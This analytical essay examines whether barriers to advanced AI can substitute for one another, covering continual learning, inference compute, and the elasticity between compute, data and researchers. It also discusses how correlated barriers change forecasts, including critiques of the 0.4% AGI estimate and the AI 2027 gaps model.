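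Simpler ways of updating a model's weights can fail completely to make up for missing context. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 27 billion parameters answered questions about long documents. Cutting the document to its last 2,000 tokens lowered the score by 8 to 47 points, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then updated the model's weights on the whole document before it answered from the last 2,000 tokens. On every benchmark, its score was within two points of its score without the update.

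For learning from practice, the two can partly replace each other. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four environments, such as repairing one piece of software or querying one database. The researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to carry over from earlier tasks. They tried leaving past attempts in the context, updating the weights by reinforcement learning, and doing both:

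| What the agent learned with | Average success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Reinforcement learning added 8.2 points by itself but only 2.2 on top of the best way of using the context. If their effects were independent, the second gain should have been about as large as the first. So the two are substitutes over much of the range, and using the context had the larger effect. This also counts against Patel's claim that prompting produces nothing close to real improvement, though all these tasks were graded automatically, and his video editors never get that kind of feedback.

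The agents that relied on context searched less often for information they had already seen, which saved time, but they also skipped checks that each new task needed. This weakness does not show up in the averages. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking while keeping the time savings.

Which continual learning method works best also depends on what has changed in the world. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Rewriting the model's instructions quickly improved its answers to finance questions, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the method moved on to biology. When facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month, reinforcement learning was best at replacing the outdated ones, although it was sensitive to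 unreliable rewards. The researchers conclude that continual learning is not a single capability, so its absence, like failures to count items in a list, may reflect several different barriers.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a result from November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its score on 490 unseen maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model submitted an edit in three of the eight reported sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, which suggests that the ability depends on size. Each session started from the original weights, so the model didn't build on its earlier improvements the way a continual learner would.

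Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025 that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it could take another five to ten years. In February 2026 Amodei saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within one or two years. Judging by published results, note-taking by leading models has improved faster in 2026 than weight updating, which researchers outside the big companies have mostly tested on small models. Companies may have better methods that they haven't described.

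### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer can sometimes get the same performance from a model with less training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Andy Jones measured the rate of this exchange in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves and, during a game, searched through possible moves. Jones varied both the training compute and the amount of search, then compared programs of equal strength. For a given strength,

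log₁₀(search compute) = −1.2 × log₁₀(training compute) + a constant

Ten times as much training made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in search, and a program with a hundredth of the training needed around 250 times the search to perform as well. Once a program searches only one position, its search can't be cut any further.

A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Suppose that Jones's rate held for a language model that costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer. A version with a tenth of the training would save $90 million but cost 15 cents per answer, and the extra 14 cents would use up the saving after about 640 million answers. Replacing training with longer thinking is therefore worthwhile for a few valuable problems, such as an open question in maths, but not for a chatbot with a billion users.

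How well extra inference compute makes up for a language model's smaller size depends on the problem. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, found that a model with extra inference compute could beat one with about 14 times as many parameters on maths problems that the smaller model already had some chance of solving. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and more pretraining was a better use of compute. The compute needed for further gains can also rise quickly, as on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where OpenAI's o3 gained only about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

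Language models turn inference compute into better answers mainly by writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### Trying again instead of getting it right first time

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes 20 steps correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If something checks each step and lets the model try once more after a mistake, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The model then completes the task with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%. It repeats only one step in 20 on average, so the extra attempts add little work.

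The calculation assumes a perfect check. If the check catches a mistake with probability c and never rejects a correct step, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95:

| Share of mistakes the check catches | Success on one step | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A check that rejects good and bad work equally often doesn't improve accuracy, however many steps it rejects, because each replacement is right 95% of the time, just like the step it replaced. Retries therefore help much more with code and proofs than with work that is hard to check.

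The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts tend to share mistakes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how a piece of software operates without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four. Sol evidently had a fair chance on some tasks and almost none on others. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, so four attempts with Sol did not match one with Astra. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, which suggests that very few tasks were beyond its ability.

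Even a small share of impossible steps limits how often a model can complete long tasks. Suppose a model can never get 1% of steps right but always gets the others right after enough checked attempts. It completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks, and more retries can't raise either figure. If each attempt at any step instead had an independent 5% chance of failing, the model would complete 61% of 200-step tasks with one checked retry per step and 98% with two. Two models can therefore perform similarly on short tasks even though retries would make only one of them reliable on long tasks.

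### When a substitute hides a barrier

Substituting one ability for another has worked best so far when the results are easy to check reliably, the substitute can handle much more than the task needs, and somebody is willing to pay for it. Programming agents often meet all three conditions. The codebase fits in the context or the agent can search it, tests catch many mistakes, and a programmer's time costs more than the tokens. The same agents might do badly in a job with no written record and no tests, so their success doesn't show that models no longer need continual learning.

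A high score can come from a strength the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had used the card too, so this was a legitimate way to win, but it was poor evidence that Astra could learn a complicated job. Epoch banned the card, and its published scores for Astra now come from games without it.

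Researchers can look for a hidden barrier by making the task longer, taking away the aid, or changing the facts halfway through, as Asawa and colleagues did with their database. If performance falls gradually, the substitute probably works well but uses more resources. If performance collapses, the missing ability still matters. A forecaster who sees only the short version of the task would conclude too early that the barrier is gone.

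Patel's video editor would be a hard test of Amodei's argument. The editor learns from months of footage and conversation, many times more than a context window can hold, and no program can check whether a clip suits the audience. Amodei expects an AI to match an editor with six months' experience by using the computer to study past edits, read viewers' reactions and ask the staff questions. In February 2026 he gave roughly even odds that this would happen within one to three years. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032.

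## Whether compute, data and researchers can replace one another

Companies build AI with chips, data and researchers, and forecasters often treat a shortage of any one of these as a separate limit on progress. Optimists answer that a company can usually make up for a shortage of one by using more of another. If good text runs out, it can use compute to produce new data, or look for algorithms that learn more from the text it has. If its researchers run out of ideas, it can train a larger model with existing methods. Better algorithms also come from many independent areas, such as network design and the software that runs the chips, so a delay in one needn't hold up the others.

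The opposing argument is that if progress needs chips, data and ideas together, the scarcest one is a bottleneck that sets the pace. Once that shortage eases, another takes its place. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes Hassabis, a founder of the company, on what was holding the industry back: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow."

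### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants to keep its costs down then uses about σ% more compute per researcher. The usual formula, which assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, is

Y = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

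where Y is research output, K is the compute that a company uses for research, L is research labour, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ) takes its place. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, so that output is also 1. A company then multiplies its research labour, perhaps by using AI models as researchers, and keeps its compute fixed. Its output becomes:

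| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 323 |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double output. Similarly, if a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times faster only cuts the total time to 50.5%, because the waiting remains. Output has a ceiling if and only if σ is below 1, so the optimists and their critics mainly disagree about whether it is.

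### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies had responded to changing prices. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave 27 company-year observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

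They then tried another model, which uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. Researchers may need experiments that large because results from small ones may not hold in large AI models. The number is the company's research compute divided by the compute needed to train its largest AI model. With this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is close enough to zero to be consistent with strict complements, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

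The same history can give both answers, depending on whether we measure compute itself or the number of full-size experiments it can run. Suppose the price of compute falls to a fifth and wages double, so labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute. A company responds by giving each employee 100 times as much compute, so the elasticity of substitution is σ = log 100 / log 10 = 2. But suppose its largest model now also takes 100 times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs 20 times as much as before, or ten times as much relative to wages, and each employee can still run exactly as many as before. The relative price changed tenfold but the number of experiments per employee didn't change, so σ = 0.

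Whitfill and Wu prefer neither model, and both estimates are fragile. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they admit it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The true ratio is poorly known. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If the true ratio was constant, its value doesn't affect σ, but σ would change if the ratio shifted as the companies grew.

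The first estimate has a similar weakness, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would put a ceiling on what researchers can achieve without more chips. So the paper doesn't establish whether σ is above or below 1. It does turn the dispute into the practical question of how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If AI systems doing research turned out to be better than people at this, they could get more out of a fixed stock of chips.

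### When AI does the research

The value of σ matters more now that AI models do some of the research on their successors. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of a model on the same chips, and each copy adds research labour, which may lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu ask whether this loop could keep accelerating with no new chips. They conclude that if σ is below 1, this would require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would already have set off an acceleration, which they find implausible.

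A company that replaces human researchers with AI is replacing them with compute, because the AI runs on chips too. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Chips that are running AI researchers can't be used for experiments, so a chip shortage is harder to get around than the simple formula implies.

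Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is. They use Epoch's capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research effort buys about 15% more efficiency.
2. Judging by past models, about 15% more efficiency raises a model's score by one point.
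3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, whose best models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. But they expect the gain per point to rise, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

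The loop can weaken at several places. AI may be able to do only part of the work, leaving people to judge which problems are worth pursuing. The company may run short of good data, or of compute for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training the next model. METR found one such weakness in its work on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. AI agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Contributors estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' result came from a single run, but it suggests that AI labour replaces human labour well for easy discoveries and poorly for later ones.

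Better algorithms may also need bigger models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. An extreme version of this idea is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 10 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, while raising T to 20 as well lifts capability to 400. In such a world, a breakthrough in algorithms would have no effect until the company had more chips. There is another possible explanation for the estimate, though. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find good methods for small ones if it stopped.

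Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two effects of better AI. It can do a larger share of research tasks, and it can produce more research on those tasks with the same chips. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold, even when people concentrate on the rest. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. The supply of chips also limits output. If a company's chips can do only as much work as its 1,000 researchers, research output can at most double, even when AI can do every task.

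In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI researchers' efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks both rise fast enough. In his main estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI researchers 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the 2 times needed, and raises the ceiling 11-fold, far more than enough. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability.

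The result depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses headcount, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, but companies' compute was also growing and probably produced some of the efficiency gains. If effort instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, his efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and his model would no longer produce the acceleration. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the loop.

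### Reports from the companies

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as summarised in the news story *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code by October, yet the company found no significant overall speed-up in its research. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, but still had to work on the rest. People also chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

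The evidence fits a weakest-link account well. If writing code is a fifth of the work of research, getting code instantly and for free speeds up the whole by only a quarter. DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and investment. The judgment that there was no significant speed-up rests on a survey of 12 senior staff, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

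In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster releases and better performance to AI that helps to develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in the same interview he said much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier, and that nothing had changed suddenly. He gave no figures for either cause.

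Xataka also mentions a bottleneck whose size can be calculated. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind AI agent, made an important piece of Gemini's software 23% faster. Whitfill and Wu put the saving in training time at 1%. That piece must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but the bottom of its range, 1.3 times, matches the 30% rise that DeepMind couldn't distinguish from chance. The companies may differ less than the headline figures suggest, and they measure progress differently. IFP, an American policy institute, concluded in August 2026 that the evidence supported rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that people understood much less about how far this would speed up AI progress.

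### Replacing scarce text

The refitted Chinchilla formula, which puts Chinchilla's own loss 0.16 above the floor, shows how far compute can make up for missing text. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more text, or only a larger model if there is no more text. The table gives the share of that 0.16 that remains:

| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Text grows too | Text stays fixed |
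|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 66% | 71% |
| 100 times | 44% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 48% |

The first tenfold increase in compute replaces text almost perfectly. Further increases help less and less, and with the text fixed, no amount of compute removes the last 48%. The formula may not hold so far outside the range of models used to fit it, but we would expect this pattern if compute and text were complements in the long run.

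A developer can also train on the same text several times. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes worked nearly as well as new text, and that the value of further passes eventually fell to nothing. If four passes counted as four times the text, the last row of the table would fall from 48% to 29%, a large gain that a developer can make only once.

Compute can also produce synthetic data, such as the checked solutions to maths problems that one model generates to train the next. 80,000 Hours rates these solutions above most web text because they include all the reasoning. The compute needed for each correct solution depends on how good the model already is. A model that solves half of the problems needs two attempts on average, one that solves one in a thousand needs 1,000, and one that solves none produces no data. Part of the gain also came from scaling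 up reinforcement learning, which used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. The compute used for reinforcement learning can therefore now grow only about as fast as the total.

Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms can replace data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper which argues that data won't be a bottleneck because most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. If Millidge is right, companies have been making up for the shortage of data by choosing it more carefully, which is a much weaker reason to think that algorithms can replace it. Better filtering of web text looks like a one-time gain, while practice tasks for reinforcement learning may be easier to keep producing, especially if AI helps to write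 them.

### Compute as the common cause

In his December reply to OpenAI, Kaplan also wrote that progress in algorithms had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. This matters for every study that separates the effects of compute and algorithms, because researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, or twelvefold together. If compute had grown only twofold, the same total would imply that algorithms improved sixfold.

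OpenAI's older models show the same thing. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of their pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining, but models trained to reason scored higher on tests such as the AIME maths exam. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when the quality of pretraining stays the same, the scores of models whose parameters anyone can download rise 52% as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He says the figure may not apply to the leading companies.

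Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if companies use most of their compute to find better algorithms, as the Epoch estimate for OpenAI suggests. A company with more chips can try more ideas, and researchers count the gains from those that work as algorithmic progress. In that case, researchers underestimate compute's share of progress, because some of the gains they credit to algorithms also depended on compute.

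Companies with few chips stay close behind the leaders partly by following their work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. Following includes using efficiency gains that American companies have already proven and buying the same practice environments more cheaply. So a single company can replace compute with other people's discoveries, but the industry as a whole can't, because somebody has to run the experiments first.

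If compute matters mainly through experiments, it is a common cause in a weaker sense than the scaling view implies. On the scaling view, a bigger training run improves every ability at once. A shortage of compute for experiments would also slow progress across the board, but researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and abilities that nobody works on may not improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-driven research to progress fastest where results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, and more slowly on abilities such as judgment or learning efficiently in a new setting. Compute could then keep growing and algorithms keep improving while some of the barriers on forecasters' lists hardly changed.

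## What linked barriers do to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster lists five barriers, each with a 50% chance of falling by 2035. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all five fall is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

Suppose the five barriers have a common cause, such as whether scaling keeps working. If it does, which has a 50% chance, each barrier independently falls with probability 0.9. Otherwise each falls with probability 0.1. Each barrier still has a 50% chance of falling overall, so a forecaster who looked at them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that all five fall is now (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 = 29.5%, more than nine times the 3.1% chance if the barriers were unrelated.

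The chance that none of the barriers falls also rises, from 3.1% to 29.5%. On average, two and a half barriers fall in either case, but a common cause makes both rapid success and general stalling more likely and the outcomes in between less likely. So evidence for a common factor in benchmark scores is a reason to widen a forecast, and to move its date earlier only if AI needs most of the barriers to fall.

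Substitution changes how many have to fall. If a strong memory can make up for a missing ability, for example, any four of the five may be enough:

| Barriers that have to fall | Chance if independent | Chance with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| Any four | 18.8% | 46% |
| Any three | 50% | 50% |
| Any two | 81.3% | 54% |
| Any one | 96.9% | 70.5% |

If one barrier need not be overcome, success becomes six times as likely when the barriers are independent, but only about 1.6 times as likely when they share a common cause. For someone who agrees with Amodei that the barriers share a cause and that progress on some can make up for failure on others, this substitution therefore raises the forecast less than it might seem to. With enough substitution, a common cause lowers the chance of success, because the main danger is then that progress stalls on every barrier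 at once.

A common cause also makes each barrier informative about the others. If one barrier has fallen by 2035, the chance that a second has too is 82%, and if two have fallen, the chance that the third has too is 89%. If the first has not fallen by then, the chance that the second has is only 18%. If the barriers were independent, each of these chances would be 50%.

If new barriers keep turning up, as Newman and Patel expect, the forecast falls proportionally more when barriers are independent than when they share a common cause. Going from five barriers to seven cuts the independent forecast by about three-quarters, from 3.1% to 0.8%, and the common-cause forecast by about a fifth, from 29.5% to 23.9%.

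### How long three barriers take

The same choice affects forecast dates. Suppose that three barriers each take a year to remove on average, and that the waiting times are exponential, so a barrier that has stood for two years is no closer to falling than a new one. Researchers might have to remove the barriers one after another, perhaps because nobody can see the second until the first has gone, or they might work on all three at once. The barriers might also have a single cause and fall together.

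| How the barriers fall | Average time until all have gone | All gone within a year | None gone after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 3 years | 8% | 37% |
| Separately, at the same time | 1.8 years | 25% | 5% |
| Together | 1 year | 63% | 37% |

The average of 1.8 years is the sum of three waits. On average, the first barrier falls after a third of a year, the second half a year later, and the last a full year after that. If any two of the three are enough, the average drops to 0.8 years because the last wait no longer counts. Substitution therefore cuts the average time by more than half, even though two of the three barriers must still fall.

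Barriers that fall one after another can still share a cause, such as how hard research in general turns out to be. Suppose there are three barriers and each takes exactly as long as the other two. The average total is still 3 years, as it would be if the barriers were independent, but the chance of finishing within one year rises from 8% to 28%, the chance of needing more than six years rises from 6% to 14%, and the median drops from 2.7 years to 2.1. So a forecaster who adds up several stages and ignores the links between them will tend to give a median that is too late and a range that is too narrow.

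### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI forecasts. Its judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, arrived at 0.4%. They took AGI to mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiplied the probabilities of ten things that would all have to happen by 2043:

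| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn new work faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
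| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Many readers saw this as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability and ends up with a product that is far too small. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but the objection is that people rarely adjust the later probabilities enough. In the example of five barriers with a common cause, the right numbers to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. A forecaster who sees the link but raises the later figures only to 60%, 65%, 70% and 70% gets 9.6% instead of 29.5%.

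Conditioning on earlier steps is hard because it means imagining that you were wrong about them. Someone who doubted the first three steps and then saw all three happen should suspect that AI is easier than they thought and raise their probabilities for the other seven.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection and admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their figures were already conditional. For example, they gave chip and power production a 46% chance because they assumed a world with AGI in sight, where companies would build factories much faster than today. Without that assumption, the figure would have been substantially lower. They also thought some steps were linked in the opposite direction, because a government that sees AGI coming is more likely to regulate it and a country that sees a rival getting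 it is more likely to start a war.

There is a limit to how much the correlations could matter. The first five steps, which concern technology and production, have a joint probability of 1.06%. If the five figures were unconditional and the steps were as strongly linked as possible, the joint probability would equal that of the least likely step, 16%. Multiplying this by the 38% joint probability of the last five steps would give a total of 6%. That is 15 times the published figure but still below the judges' range, and it assumes that the two forecasters had ignored the links entirely, which they hadn't.

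A more serious objection is that the list includes five events that could push the world off the path to AGI but none that could push it back on. One critic suggested three: an international race like the space race, an expensive early AGI that makes the missing scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. The table shows how this and the other changes affect the published numbers.

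| Change to the calculation | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailments at all | 1.1% |
| First five steps as strongly linked as possible | 6.0% |
| Three helpful surprises, each with a 1% chance | 3.3% |
| Three helpful surprises, each with a 5% chance | 14.5% |

The last two rows assume that any one surprise is enough to meet the date. That is generous, because speeding up a world that would otherwise miss the date by decades is harder than delaying one that is barely on track. Still, the two forecasters conceded in an online discussion that they had set aside no probability for such surprises, and that including them gives much higher numbers. As with the "any four of five" effect, when a product is as small as 0.4%, almost any route that avoids one of the steps will be likelier than the route that needs them all.

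So the 0.4% looks too low even for someone who accepts most of the individual estimates, mainly because of the missing routes and less because of the correlations. Whether the figure should be 5% or 50% depends mostly on the two steps with the lowest estimates, learning and cost. For learning, the critics argued that thousands of copies practising in parallel could replace years of one learner's experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this works only where a computer can simulate the task cheaply. The cost step rests on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and they were very unsure how that compares with what an AI would need.

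### Adding up the gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely known scenario from 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. One of the forecasts behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has engineers.

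The forecasters' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", adds up the time needed to overcome each barrier instead of multiplying probabilities. It starts on the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a second opinion.

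| Gap | Lifland, median months | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
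| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation draws a size for each gap from a wide distribution, adds them up and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up the research. In April 2025, the median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Adding the gaps means assuming that they close one after another, which is the slowest arrangement in the earlier table. Lifland and Jurkovic justify this by defining each milestone as everything in the previous one plus something harder. Each gap is then the extra time needed after the earlier ones have closed, which is why some are so small. Lifland estimates a gap of only 1.4 months for interacting projects because a system that can already handle month-long tasks and huge codebases would have most of the skills it needs. The gap sizes therefore already reflect part of the common cause, just as conditional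 probabilities do when they are multiplied together.

The simulation draws the sizes of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because Lifland and Jurkovic thought the gaps' difficulties were probably correlated. They simulate the first gap separately. If the other six were independent, the chance that all six turn out shorter than their medians would be 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.7 it is about 22%, and the chance that all six turn out longer is the same. This is close to the common-cause example, and it helps to explain why Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. The 0.7 looks like a judgment, since there was no record of past gaps from which to estimate it.

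Two forecasts treated the cost barrier very differently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of cheap running costs within twenty years at 16%. Lifland expected a 30-fold improvement in both cost and speed to take about seven months, based partly on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given benchmark score had been falling about 50-fold a year. But Lifland started from a system that already worked at roughly human cost, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the brain.

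### What the critics of the gaps model attacked

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. The critic was fairly mild about the gaps, describing them as simple direct estimates and objecting mainly that nobody can check a guess about the shortcomings of a technology that doesn't exist yet. The critic also found an inconsistency in the codebase gap. Lifland assumed that the length of task AI can handle would double every three months, but by that stage the model's faster-than-exponential curve would have it doubling every 1.2 months.

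Most of the critique concerned what came before the gaps. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it because they had set the date for matching the best people by judgment. The critic also attacked the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this assumption a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the roughly 16 doublings from 15-minute tasks to tasks of ten working years take 73 months at a constant pace, but 37 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. At that accelerating pace, an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of any length before the end of 2028, however short the tasks it starts from.

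Lifland and Jurkovic argued for this curve on the grounds that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If so, the barriers to long tasks largely share a cause, and removing the early ones also removes many of the later ones. The critic doubted this, partly because the training data contain far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

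In reply, Lifland and a colleague accepted several corrections and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They defended the guesses by arguing that leaving out an important factor for lack of data is also a guess, and a worse one. They called the model the least bad one available. Their argument is a fair defence of estimating the gaps, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Neither side spent much time on the correlation of 0.7, even though it strongly affects the range.

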